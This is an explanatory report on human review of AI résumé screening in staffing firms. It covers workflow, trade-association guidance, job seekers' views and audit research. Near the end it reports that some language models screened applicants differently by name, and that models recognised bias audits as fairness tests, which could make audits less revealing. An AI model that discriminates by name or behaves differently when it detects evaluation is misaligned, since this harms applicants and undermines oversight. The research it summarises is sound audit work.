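# Human review of AI résumé screening in staffing firms before candidates reach clients

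## Where does AI résumé screening sit in a staffing firm's work?

Staffing firms find workers for other companies, their clients, either as temporary staff on the firm's own payroll or as permanent hires for a fee. Many staffing firms now use screening software to score, rank or reject applicants based on their résumés or their answers to a few questions. The firm then presents a few candidates to the client, who chooses among them and never sees the rest. Human review means that a recruiter examines a candidate after the software produces a result and before the firm acts on it, whether by presenting the candidate to the client or by rejecting them. Whether this review is worthwhile, and for which candidates, depends first on how the firm works and how it makes money.

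### From job order to placement

The work begins with a job order, in which the client asks the firm to fill a position and lists the requirements. Someone at the firm has to turn the order into criteria, and AI is already used at this step. *AI Acceleration* (Stone, 2026), an article in the American Staffing Association's magazine, describes how recruiters at the IT staffing firm Procom put a job order into a prompt and receive ten prescreening questions with the appropriate answers. A recruiter on her second day can do it. No candidates are being considered yet, but if the recruiter records a client's passing preference as a requirement, it will count against every applicant who doesn't meet it.

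Some candidates apply through a job board or the firm's website. Others are already in the firm's database from an earlier search, or come by referral, which 39% of agencies call their best source according to Avionté's *What the 2026 State of Staffing Report Reveals About Growth*, a software vendor's summary of an industry survey. Unlike applicants, people in the database usually don't know they are being considered. At National Recruiting Consultants, which staffs school districts, the team filters its applicant tracking system (the database where a firm keeps candidates and job orders) for, say, credentialed school psychologists within a certain radius of Dallas, then texts hundreds of people almost at once. A psychologist whose credential is recorded incorrectly gets no text and so doesn't learn about the job.

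The British agency Reed is testing an AI agent (software that carries out several steps by itself) that searches a database of millions of jobseekers and draws up a shortlist. Its chief executive, James Reed, says in The Irish Times' *‘People like dealing with people’* (2025) that the AI will not reject people and that humans decide who goes forward. This is partly right, since the agent mostly finds people who had not applied for anything. But for someone who did apply, being left off the shortlist is much the same as being rejected.

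Next the tool gives each candidate a fit score, a number or grade for how well the person matches the job order. The recruiter calls the candidates near the top, asks about pay, availability and interest, and picks which ones to present to the client. Presenting a candidate for a job order is called a submission. At Procom, formatting the résumés and writing the notes for three submissions used to take perhaps three hours and now takes 15 minutes. The client reads the submissions, interviews candidates and chooses one. When that person starts work, the firm has made a placement.

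Some rough numbers help. Declan Fitzgerald, who ran hiring at the technology company Apollo, speaks in The Irish Times' *‘There is certainly pressure on people to stay relevant in this economy’* (2026) of tools that cut 300 applicants to 15. Suppose a staffing firm's tool does the same and the recruiter submits three of the 15. The client has then seen three people and the recruiter 15, and no human being has looked at the other 285. (Fitzgerald was describing an employer's own team, so this is an illustration and not a measured average for staffing firms.)

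Who employs the worker and who makes the hiring decision depend on the type of business. In temporary staffing, the firm employs the worker, while the client directs the work and pays the firm for the hours. A client that needs forty warehouse workers by Monday may not interview any of them, and in that case the firm's screening is in practice the hiring decision. In permanent placement, the firm decides which candidates the client sees, and the client makes the final choice and employs the person. In recruitment process outsourcing, the client hands all or part of its own hiring process to the staffing firm, which handles applications addressed to the client, often under the client's name. The client could review the people who were screened out, since they applied to it, but it hired the firm to avoid doing that work. Large firms offer all of these services. Robert Walters, whose results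 are covered in LBC's *AI has caused ‘very good’ disruption to job market, recruiter boss says*, has permanent and temporary recruitment, executive search and an outsourcing arm.

### How a résumé becomes a score, and a score a decision

A screening tool first has to parse the résumé into fields such as job titles, employers, dates and qualifications. Millennium Post's *How AI is changing HR & hiring* mentions that such systems also look for inconsistencies in what they extract. Any parsing error affects the later steps, so if the parser misses a job because it was listed in a second column, every later step uses a résumé without that job.

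The simplest way to score the fields is by rules, such as requiring the word "forklift" and a current licence. Salesforce's *Agentic prescreening helps the Adecco Group find top candidates fast* is a supplier's account of the tool it sold to one of the largest staffing groups. In its example, a job requires candidates to live within 20 miles of a distribution centre, have warehouse experience and be available immediately, and the match score reflects how many of these criteria a candidate meets. If the score is a simple count and two candidates are both available immediately, one with ten years of warehouse experience who lives 21 miles away scores two out of three, the same as one who lives nearby but has never worked in a warehouse.

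Matching models allow for differences in wording. They convert the job order and the résumé into two lists of numbers, vectors *j* and *r*, which lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| |*j*|), which approaches 1 as the texts grow more alike. Such a model can connect "stock controller" with "inventory clerk", which a keyword rule would treat as unrelated. But the score measures similarity of text, so applicants can raise it by copying the advertisement into their résumés without becoming more suitable. Other matching models learn from past outcomes, such as which candidates recruiters submitted, and so reproduce those recruiters' habits.

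The newest tools use large language models. The firm supplies the résumé, the job order and a list of criteria, and the model returns a grade on each criterion, often with a sentence of justification. The fit score can then be a weighted sum of the grades. These tools handle odd careers and unusual phrasing better than earlier ones, and recruiters can read the justifications. But the justifications are also generated text, and may not accurately describe how the model produced the grades.

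The firm must decide how to use these scores before they can affect who gets through. With a cut-off, the firm picks a threshold *t* and passes every candidate who scores at least *t*. The length of the list varies, and each candidate's result depends on their own score. With a ranking, the firm takes the top *k*, say 15, so a candidate who scores 80 may get through one day but fail on another when twenty stronger people have applied. A ranking can also exclude candidates without formally rejecting them. If the recruiter starts at the top and stops when she has enough people to submit, she may never read the résumé in 200th place, even though that candidate remains open in the system. Salesforce says Adecco's tool gives recruiters a prioritised short list to start from, so recruiters decide how far down to go.

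### Two errors, one of them out of sight

A screening tool can pass an unsuitable candidate (a false positive) or reject a suitable one (a false negative). Raising the threshold for passing reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the same 300 applicants could do the job well. The tool passes 15 applicants, ten of them suitable, so it has wrongly passed five and wrongly screened out 20. The recruiter calls all 15 and has a fair chance of finding the five who are unsuitable. She submits three of the ten suitable candidates, the client hires one, and everyone involved is satisfied. The 20 applicants wrongly screened out have lost their chance, and nothing in the firm's records shows that they were suitable.

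The five would have come to light eventually even without her. A client can spot an unsuitable candidate at interview or in the first weeks of work, and the firm hears about it. In an Institute for Corporate Productivity survey, summarised by the staffing trade publication StaffingHub, 67% of senior hiring executives had detected fabricated credentials that had got through initial screening. The survey covered executives in hiring generally, and the screening need not have been by AI. Hope Bradford of Kelly Services, another large staffing firm, told Stone that when a poor match leaves early, the firm has to start over with a client who trusts it less.

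No such message comes back about the twenty. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models this problem formally. In its model, no firm can observe a worker's skill until some firm hires that worker, so firms have to predict skill from visible characteristics, using only the data they have. If they start out underestimating some kind of worker, they hire few of them and don't get the observations that would correct the estimate. Firms in the model hire directly. A staffing firm is arguably worse placed, at least in permanent placement, because the client is the one who sees the person work.

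A staffing firm occasionally discovers that its screening tool rejected a suitable applicant. A rival agency may submit that person and win the placement, but the first firm will know only that it lost unless someone searches its rejected applicants for the name of the person hired. These errors are harder to overlook when candidates are scarce. A firm with thirty suitable applicants can lose twenty and still fill the position, but a firm with only two may lose the placement if the tool rejects one.

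### Where the money comes from

Agencies usually charge the client a percentage of a hire's first-year salary, according to Báo Mới's *Các công ty tuyển dụng bối rối vì AI*, a Vietnamese article that relays CNBC's interviews with recruiters. Fitzgerald told The Irish Times that the fee for senior leaders can reach 30 to 35% of total pay, or about €100,000 on a €300,000 package, paid in three instalments. In temporary staffing, the firm earns a margin on each hour worked. Either way, it earns nothing from an applicant it never submits, however good. Firms also have little money to spend on extra care. One technology supplier in Stone's article puts their net margins at 3 to 5%.

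Clients often give the same job order to several firms, and when two firms submit the same person, the client commonly credits whichever submitted first. In Bullhorn's *Market outlook*, a 2026 industry report by a company that sells software to staffing firms, competition from other firms ranks as the second biggest obstacle to winning new business. Among firms in the report whose revenue grew by 25% or more, 56% place someone in under ten days on average, and 22% do so in three days or less. Salesforce says employers expect a short list in as little as two hours and that a 48-hour delay is enough to lose the business. Both companies sell products meant to speed up hiring, which is a reason to discount their claims slightly. But Bradford, who has to deliver that speed, also says it often determines whether a client renews. Employers are also getting faster without agencies. StaffingHub cites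 figures from Employ Inc., which makes hiring software, showing that its customers screened candidates 13% faster than a year earlier while applications rose by 24%.

For the staffing firm, an hour spent reviewing screened-out candidates delays the submission and can at most produce a better candidate for a client who would probably have been satisfied with the ones at hand. Fitzgerald faced this trade-off as an employer. He distrusted an algorithm he did not understand, so he told his team to read the applications one by one. They agreed, but said this would leave them no time for referrals and direct approaches, which he considers better sources of hires.

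Recruiters did not read every application carefully before these tools existed. Kartik Narayan, who heads the Indian jobs platform Apna, told Millennium Post that recruiters never spoke to a large percentage of applicants because they lacked the capacity. An Adecco manager recalls recruiters spending half an hour combing through applications to get candidates on the phone. For 300 applications, that would be six seconds each. A tool that drops twenty suitable people may therefore still do better than a recruiter who read the first fifty résumés and stopped. But the tool applies one set of criteria to the whole pile, and to every job order on which the firm uses it, so a mistake in the criteria recurs in a way that a tired recruiter's lapses do not.

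### How far the tools have spread

Adecco's prescreening agent is among the best documented examples. Applicants who opt in answer recruiter-approved questions about availability, location, eligibility and key skills, and the agent scores them against the role. Salesforce reports that the agent has completed more than 65,000 conversations since April 2025, that about half of invited candidates take part, and that prescreened candidates are twice as likely to get hired. The hiring figure is weak evidence that the agent scores candidates well, because people who answer the questions are presumably keener and more available than people who don't, and would have done better under any screening method.

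The scale has grown considerably since then. The Adecco Group's *Adecco surpasses one million AI-powered candidate interactions, cutting time-to-deliver by 50%* (2026) reports 1.2 million interactions by June, including 250,000 completed interviews for 50,000 jobs in ten countries. This count covers agents at seven stages of recruitment, including onboarding and customer service, so it is not comparable with the earlier figure of 65,000. In March, The Adecco Group (2026) set a target of having such agents support more than half of Adecco's revenues by the end of the year. In the interviews relayed by Báo Mới, a senior manager of the group in Britain says that the agents do not make hiring decisions and that candidates can always ask to speak to a person. The June announcement, however, lists shortlisting among the tasks that the agents automate. The two statements are compatible because shortlisting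 is not hiring, but the shortlist is what matters for most applicants.

Mint reported in October 2026 that AI tools are taking over résumé sourcing, background checks, skill matching and first interviews at recruitment companies. Some firms have built their own tools. Others outsource the initial phase of hiring to AI platforms, and their recruiters may never see the candidates those platforms screen out. Mint and Stanciuc (2026), in *Recruiters chase specialised AI roles as their own jobs come under threat*, both found that staffing firms are moving towards jobs that need complex skills and longer experience. These jobs have few suitable applicants, so wrongly screening one out is more likely to cost the firm a fee than it would be for other jobs.

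For the industry as a whole there are two surveys from 2026, and at first sight they disagree. Bullhorn (2026) questioned nearly 2,300 recruitment professionals around the world in November and December 2025. Its report has almost everyone using AI to some degree, though fewer than half of firms use it for any single recruitment function and only 10% have it throughout their workflow. StaffingHub found that 46% of agencies use AI in no process at all, 18% in one or two, 14% in three or four, and 22% in five or more. Its sample is much smaller, 231 respondents, and just over half of the agencies have nine recruiters or fewer. The questions differ too: a recruiter who asks a chatbot to polish an email uses AI "to some degree", but her agency may well not count it as a process. (StaffingHub itself warns against comparing the 46% with its figure from the year before, when 61% used AI somewhere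 in the business.)

Both surveys link AI to growth. In StaffingHub's data, 56% of agencies without AI lost revenue in 2025, against 31% of the heaviest users, but StaffingHub acknowledges that agencies with money to grow also had money to buy software. Neither survey reports what share of firms let a tool reject applicants without a recruiter looking, or rank them so low that no one reads their résumés.

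### Four places for a person

A recruiter can step in before the tool runs by setting its criteria, as Adecco's recruiters do when they approve the questions and adjust the requirements. This takes little effort and applies to every applicant. Changing the 20-mile limit to 25, for example, brings back everyone between those distances. But the recruiter has no résumé in front of her at this stage and may not foresee whom a reasonable-looking rule will exclude.

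She can also examine the passed candidates before submission. Much of this happens anyway, since the list is short and somebody has to find out whether each candidate wants the job. She can catch the five wrongly passed people in the example above this way, but she cannot recover any of the twenty, however careful she is.

To recover a suitable applicant who was screened out and hasn't followed up, someone has to review the screened-out candidates, whether all of them, a sample, or those just below the cut-off. This review covers the longest list and is the least likely to lead to a fee.

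Finally, a firm can review résumés on appeal, reading only those of rejected candidates who ask for a person to look again. But candidates have to know they were judged before they can appeal, and the school psychologist who got no text message doesn't know. Adecco's offer of a conversation with a person goes some way towards an appeal, but talking to someone doesn't necessarily mean that the score will be reconsidered.

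Firms tend to use "human in the loop" for any of the four. Kelly Services requires "defined human-in-the-loop checkpoints" for every AI capability in Bradford's portfolio, a sensible rule that leaves open where the checkpoints are. A staffing firm whose recruiters review only the candidates who pass the screen can truthfully say that a person approves every submission, even though no one would have read 285 of the 300 applications in the example.

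## What do staffing associations and firms say about human review?

Staffing trade associations all want people to stay in charge of AI, and most firms that discuss it publicly say the same. They can agree easily because the wording is broad. "Human oversight" may mean that a recruiter reads the résumés the tool rejected, or only that the recruiter phones the few candidates it recommended.

### Ten principles from the World Employment Confederation

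The World Employment Confederation (WEC) is the industry's international body. Its members are national trade associations and some of the largest staffing companies. In March 2023 it adopted the ten principles in its two-page *Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The first principle, human-centric design, only requires AI systems to benefit individuals and society, which a tool could do with no recruiter involved. The second, "human in command", is more relevant to human review. Under it, AI systems should augment what people can do, with clear processes to keep those systems "under human direction and control at all times". The seventh principle, accountability, makes whoever deploys an AI system responsible for its use at all times.

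A firm can control a tool without reviewing what it does to individual applicants. If a manager sets the criteria, can move the threshold and can switch the software off, the tool is under human direction on any ordinary reading, even if nobody reads the 285 rejected applications in the earlier example. Accountability means that the firm can't blame its supplier for those rejections, which gives it a reason to check some of them but doesn't require it to. The principle is also unclear about who "deploys" a tool when several companies are involved. Some staffing firms now send applicants to an outside AI platform, which runs the software while the staffing firm relies on the results.

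WEC's sixth principle, on safety and security, includes monitoring how well a model performs. Although WEC doesn't say so, measuring a screening tool's performance requires looking at some of the people it rejected, so this principle comes closer to requiring review than "human in command" does.

The World Employment Confederation (WEC) announced its code in *WEC adopts Code of Ethical Principles in the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and said that members have a duty to apply it. In *AI at work*, Van Nieuwenhuyze (2025) calls the code binding on 43 national federations and 13 corporate members. Most staffing firms are therefore connected to it only indirectly, through a national association, and the code has no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty. Van Nieuwenhuyze, who chairs WEC's taskforce on technology, also has an interest in describing the code as strong, because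 he cites it in arguing that Europe needs no new legislation on AI in employment, including a proposed EU directive on algorithmic management. His argument would be stronger if the code included requirements specific enough for others to see when a firm had broken them.

Healy (2023), who chaired the taskforce that led the work on the code, concedes in *Ethical Principles for the Use of AI* that AI can introduce bias, but adds that processes without AI carry the same risk. That risk extends to human review, since recruiters who check the tool bring their own preferences to the job.

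The World Employment Confederation (WEC) followed the code with a toolkit in March 2025. According to its announcement, *WEC Releases Toolkit to Help HR Companies Navigate AI Regulation* (2025), the toolkit begins with a glossary of EU AI Act terms, explains how to implement transparency and human oversight, and provides templates for firms that build or buy AI systems. The toolkit is the WEC publication most likely to contain a practical rule for recruiters, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

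The World Employment Confederation also quotes Luc Triangle, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, on its website. He wants humans to keep making recruitment decisions. The World Employment Confederation represents employers and quotes him with approval, so it presumably expects his demand, as worded, to place little burden on its members.

### The American Staffing Association since 2022

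In August 2022 the American Staffing Association (2022), the US trade association, wrote to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. State and local legislators had proposed requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias and tell candidates in advance that they use it. The association asked that software suppliers, or neutral third parties under contract to them, do any such audits. It also wanted employers who rely in good faith on audited software to have a defence against claims that the software has an unlawful adverse impact. It said that a posting on the employer's website should be enough notice for candidates.

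ASA's members stood to gain from this, since it would shift the cost of audits and much of the liability to software companies. But some of the practical objections are sound. Thousands of staffing firms use the same few products, and having each firm audit them separately would be wasteful. A waiting period after notice would also be unworkable for substitute teachers, who may get an assignment that starts the day after they apply. ASA didn't propose human review as an alternative safeguard.

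According to the submission, when a staffing firm advertises on a job board such as Indeed or Monster, the board recommends and ranks candidates, sometimes with a numerical score. The firm generally doesn't know how the ranking works and has no access to the candidates the board rejected. A promise to check screened-out candidates can therefore cover only those in the firm's own systems, where a single advertisement can still bring in thousands of résumés.

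The American Staffing Association (ASA) wrote its August 2025 guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence in Staffing*, with Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm that is an ASA member and sponsor. The guide's chapter on interview tools warns of over-reliance and contains ASA's clearest statement on who should decide: the employer, not the tool, "must be the final decision-maker". The guide also recommends that AI supplement human judgement and that firms audit regularly for bias, although ASA had argued in 2022 that a firm could not meaningfully audit an outside platform. Ideally, according to the guide, staffing firms should also consult legal counsel, a service Fisher Phillips sells, before they adopt such tools.

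The problem with ASA's rule is that it covers only the "final" decision. In permanent placement, the client makes that decision, so the staffing firm meets the rule however it screens. In temporary staffing, the firm may make the final decision itself, but only about the people still under consideration. One of the guide's own examples is a hiring tool that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Those applicants needed a person to check the first decision. Elsewhere, the guide lists reviewing résumés among the "repetitive, administrative tasks" that recruiters no longer need to waste time on. ASA may not have meant this, but its wording allows a firm to follow both pieces of advice by letting the tool read the résumés and having a person choose among the remaining candidates.

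The same summer, ASA's magazine ran a cover story by Chris Loope, a technology executive and consultant in the staffing industry. *Responsible Recruiting in the Age of AI* (Loope, 2025) recommends that each firm write an AI playbook with eight parts, including a risk assessment, independent validation before deployment and a procedure for responding to errors. The fifth part is human oversight, which Loope describes as "defined touchpoints for human review of AI recommendations". This is more useful than a general call for oversight because the firm has to write down where a person steps in, though the firm still chooses those points. The phrase "AI recommendations" also applies more clearly to candidates a tool puts forward than to someone it ranks 200th, about whom it has made no recommendation.

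A year later Loope told Stone that AI agents would eventually run the whole process, from finding candidates to invoicing the client, and that firms without proper governance would "stay stuck at human-in-the-loop forever". His company, Pedagogue Systems, sells a platform for AI governance, so he benefits if firms see governance as the way to end manual checking. Still, a firm that has tested its tool on its own candidates and keeps records of the results might need fewer checks than one that has done neither. Amy Yackowski, a consultant to staffing firms whom Stone also interviewed, says that when a firm doesn't define which decisions need human judgement, its staff have to work out the limits of their own authority as they go.

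In the same article, Hope Bradford of Kelly Services, a member of the American Staffing Association (ASA) technology taskforce, says the taskforce was still developing guidance on responsible AI use in spring 2026. ASA then scheduled an hour-long session on ethical AI practice with two Fisher Phillips lawyers for 20 August. According to ASA's *From Guardrails to Guiderails*, the session would teach staffing leaders to apply EEOC guidance and emerging rules, distinguish what they should avoid from how they can proceed, and evaluate their own AI use for compliance risk. The advertised aims don't include human review, though the lawyers may well have discussed it.

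### British guidance, much of it for members only

The Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), which represents UK recruitment agencies, says on its public page about AI that agencies should be transparent about how they use AI tools, audit them regularly for bias and maintain human oversight in decision-making. The page devotes one sentence to this advice on ethical use and refers readers to a government framework for more.

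REC keeps its detailed advice for members. Recruiter's *REC reveals new AI knowledge hub for members* (2025) describes a collection of case studies, data guidelines and regulatory help, with tips from members such as starting from a specific problem. Trade associations normally reserve some benefits for members, but rejected candidates and clients who want to know how an agency screens can't hold it to advice they can't read.

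In 2026 a new Prime Minister raised concerns about AI and video interviews in hiring. Maxine Bligh, chief membership and innovation officer at the Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), replied in *REC response to Prime Minister’s comments on recruitment* that AI tools are helpful, "even essential", when applications come in huge volumes, but that making the right call takes skill and professionalism. She told recruiters to "go digital where it matters and human where it counts". If AI is essential at high volume, then the digital part is the first cut, where most applicants drop out.

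REC has also worked with the government on guidance. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's guidance, mentions that REC co-published advice on data-driven recruitment tools in December 2021. The department recommends measures such as impact assessments, bias audits, performance tests and user feedback, and says that firms should repeat many of them at different stages of buying and using a tool. A performance test could show that a tool rejects suitable candidates, but it would not bring back those already rejected.

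The Association of Professional Staffing Companies (APSCo) has published a guide to AI regulation in several countries. APSCo Global urges firms to appoint a board-level AI lead, conduct risk assessments, train all their staff and hold suppliers accountable for security. Its policy director, Tania Bowers, says recruiters must ensure human oversight and be ready to show how they reach decisions. APSCo's *AI Legal Resources* include notes on writing separate AI policies for a firm's own staff, its clients and its candidates. The client policy could be important because clients otherwise have no reason to ask what happened to applicants they never saw.

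Staffing Industry Analysts, a research and advisory company that many staffing firms subscribe to, appears to have no public guidance on human review.

### Where firms draw the line

Staffing firms tend to use AI for the early stages of hiring and recruiters for the later ones. Thomas Ioele, chief executive of the staffing company TalentBridge, told Newsweek that the company's AI recruiter, Caroline, handles outreach, scheduling and initial screening. Human recruiters assess motivation, fit and long-term potential, and draw the final conclusions (Mills, 2026, *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*). Ioele also thinks candidates should know which parts of the process use AI, what information it evaluates, how much weight its output carries and whether a person reviews the assessment before a decision.

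This division suits TalentBridge well, because the firm sells its recruiters' judgement and needs the time Caroline saves. But the division doesn't settle the important case, in which Caroline's initial screening removes an applicant and no recruiter ever reaches a "final conclusion" about that person. Ioele's disclosure rule would at least reveal this, because TalentBridge would have to tell the applicant whether anyone had looked at the assessment.

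Volt, a US staffing firm, describes its approach as "AI recommends; recruiters decide". WRS, a recruitment firm, tells candidates in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage & Governance Policy* that AI may support searching, matching and ranking while people maintain oversight. Bradford told Stone that Kelly Services uses a chatbot to screen candidates against the job requirements so that recruiters can concentrate on those who are moving forward. She is more specific about AI agents, saying that before Kelly deploys one, her team defines what it may do, when it must pass a case to a person and what record it keeps. But the uses she describes are in supplier onboarding, internal knowledge articles and service requests, where a mistake wouldn't cause an applicant to miss out on a job.

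The trade publication StaffingHub lists not defining which decisions need human involvement as one of the mistakes staffing firms make with AI. It suggests that firms take one workflow, such as intake to shortlist to submission, and ask where a human decision matters most.

### The case for letting AI talk to everyone

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software to employers, thinks the industry is arguing about the wrong stage of hiring. Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, says in The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) that only five in 100 applications reach an interview and that more human interviews can't close the gap. He proposes offering every applicant a voice interview with AI, while people stay accountable for every hiring decision. Ophir Samson, the company's head of voice AI, says in TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates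 failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* that most applicants were never going to speak to a person anyway, so he sees the choice as between having their résumé lost in a pile and getting 15 minutes to tell their story.

Greenhouse profits directly if employers accept this, because it agreed in May to buy Ezra AI Labs, the voice interviewing software company Samson founded (Greenhouse, 2026).

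The arithmetic is still right. A recruiter would need 75 hours to interview all 300 applicants in the earlier example for 15 minutes each, and a client who wants a short list this week won't wait that long. Large employers describe the same problem. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, receives about 1.5 million applications a year, and its chief people officer says in Entrepreneur's *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process* that no recruiting team could get to them all. Zapier, a software company, says AI interviews let it screen up to five times as many applicants as before and find "hidden gems" whose résumés would not have got them through.

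Some evidence also weighs against relying on résumés at all. In Greenhouse's survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, almost 90% acknowledged that they had probably rejected genuine applications because they thought AI had generated them. A recruiter who reads the screened-out résumés can make the same mistake. TechCentral.ie reports that 36% of the UK and Irish employers in the survey who already use AI interviews say they found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. This figure reflects employers' impressions and has no comparison group, but it does concern wrongly screened-out candidates, whom most of the industry's guidance never mentions.

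Greenhouse's argument has two weaknesses as a case against human review. First, it shows that people can't interview everyone, but reviewing screened-out candidates would normally mean reading their résumés. At two minutes each, the 285 résumés would take nine and a half hours, and a sample of 30 would take one. Second, an AI interview adds another assessment to the screening, and the employer still has to decide whether anyone looks at the people who do badly. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey of 2,950 active job seekers, found that 28% of those who completed an AI interview went on to the next round, 13% received a formal rejection and 51% never heard back. Greenhouse (2026) told customers in June that the hiring decision is always theirs, but it is hard to say who, if anyone, decided about the applicants who never heard back.

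Employers seem to want both human and AI interviews. Nine in ten of those surveyed in the UK and Ireland had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half of these had added another human interview, but 41% already use AI interviews. A staffing firm that used AI interviews would not reach every applicant, because some decline them. At Adecco, about half of those invited declined.

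### What job seekers ask for

*'Not a chatbot'* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a poll of more than 3,000 workers by Staffmark Group, a US staffing company. For the period between application and interview, when screening happens, 70% preferred a human-led process and 30% a technology-led one. For job search and application, the split was 53% to 47%. Job seekers' stated preferences depend a good deal on who asks, and Staffmark benefits from this result because it sells the services of human recruiters. "Human-led" is also a loose term, since a worker who gets a call from a recruiter might well describe the process that way even if software had chosen whom to call.

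Greenhouse, which sells AI interviews, reported that candidates want better AI rather than less of it. In its survey, only 19% wanted less AI in hiring, while 46% wanted the option of a human interview and 44% wanted employers to disclose the use of AI at the start. A smaller share, 38%, wanted to know that a human reviews the AI's evaluation before any decision. "Any decision" would include a rejection, so these job seekers are asking for more than the human final decision-maker ASA describes.

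The same survey also supports the opposite sales pitch. It found that 38% of candidates had walked away from a hiring process because of an AI interview and another 12% would. StaffingHub uses these figures to tell staffing firms that a human-led service is a strength they undersell. By November, The Irish Times had reported a newer Greenhouse finding that 8% of British and Irish job seekers would flatly turn down an interview with AI. The two surveys cover different countries and ask different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that opinion has changed.

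It isn't clear that candidates think people are fairer, either. In a 2023 American Staffing Association poll, 49% of employed US job seekers thought AI recruiting tools were more biased than humans. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, respondents reported bias about equally often from AI and human interviewers, with 36% perceiving age bias and 27% racial bias from each. The first poll measured a general belief and the second measured what people thought had happened to them, so the two don't show a trend. But candidates who ask for a human reviewer may care less about a fairer result than about talking to a person who can explain the rejection.

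### Would the guidance change what a recruiter does?

Nothing in the public guidance from WEC, ASA, REC or APSCo would lead a staffing firm to prefer a form of human review that can find suitable candidates the AI rejected. Suppose three firms each use AI to screen the same 300 applicants and pass 15. At the first, a recruiter reads only the 15 résumés that passed. At the second, the recruiter also gets a list of the other 285 names and scores and approves all the rejections with one click. At the third, the recruiter reads 30 of the 285 rejected résumés without seeing their scores and notes which of those people she would have called. All three firms can say that humans are in command, that a person makes the final decision and that they have a defined touchpoint for review, but only the third could find a suitable person among the 285.

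None of these bodies suggests how long a recruiter should spend on each candidate or how many candidates she can properly review in a day, either, so under their guidance a glance counts as human review just as a careful reading does.

Loope and the people he interviewed say the most about what information a reviewer needs. Ben Eubanks, an HR technology analyst, described a tool that shows recruiters why it ranked certain candidates highly, and he thinks this should be standard. Fernando Rodriguez-Villa, whose company AdeptID sells matching software with published explanations of its models, says recruiters are unlikely to trust a recommendation they can't understand. Both are talking about candidates near the top. A recruiter looking for people who were wrongly screened out would need the reasons for their low scores and their original résumés, in case the software misread them.

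Loope also comes closest to explaining how a firm could tell whether its use of AI is working. He lists six measures of success, including time-to-hire, the diversity of candidate pools, candidates' ratings of their experience, and quality of hire compared with the period before AI. None counts suitable candidates the tool rejected, although Hilke Schellmann, a journalist he interviewed, cites a study in which 90% of executives admitted that their systems rejected qualified candidates. Quality of hire can't reveal this error because it covers only people who were hired. Another measure, recruiters' trust in AI recommendations, could be misleading because trust rises when recruiters stop checking the recommendations as well as when the tool improves.

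Some of the vagueness is reasonable. APSCo tells its members to adapt its materials because each business has its own risks and constraints, and an amount of time that suits an executive search would be excessive for forty warehouse jobs. But a rule about *which* candidates to review needn't depend on the type of job. *Recruitment rewired*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that employers who rely on meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. In 2022, ASA specified who should test hiring software, that testing should happen at least once a year, and that the supplier should publish the results. These tasks were all for suppliers, and ASA's member firms still have to write their own procedures for the work their recruiters would do.

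## What mistakes do AI screening tools make with résumés?

In Greenhouse's 2026 US survey, which included 665 recruiters and hiring managers, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. The survey doesn't show how often this happens, since someone who never looks at the rejected candidates can't know. Researchers can learn more by giving a model résumés they have altered and seeing which ones it favours. Most of them test general-purpose language models with a short prompt. The products staffing firms buy may run on the same models but add their own criteria and instructions, so the error rates below show what can go wrong but don't predict how often it will in any one product.

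### Does the applicant's name change the result?

The standard test for discrimination, which is older than AI, is to send out pairs of applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a race or a gender, and count the replies. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. The method also works on software. If everything else is the same, a consistent difference in results must come from the name.

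Wilson and Caliskan tested matching models, which score how similar texts are, in 2024. *Invisible Filters* (2025) summarises their result as a disadvantage for Black and female names. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) agrees about Black names but reports that the models favoured women. Whichever summary is right about gender, later models behave differently.

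Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen large language models. Each model saw one profile at a time with a real entry-level job posting and answered yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, gave the White and the Black name the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs. It passed only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names across all pairs. None of the thirteen models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names. Some, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no clear gap. The others favoured Black names, by up to 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B from July 2024. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

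The average gap between groups can be smaller than the effect of a name on individuals. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. Only the Black name got through in roughly 2,200 of these pairs, and only the White name in roughly 1,500. A different name would have changed the outcome for many applicants of both races, but most of these changes cancel out in the average.

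Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points. Candidates listed first had a small advantage, about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

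Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in this kind of test. When they asked the models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Gao and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem by showing one profile at a time.

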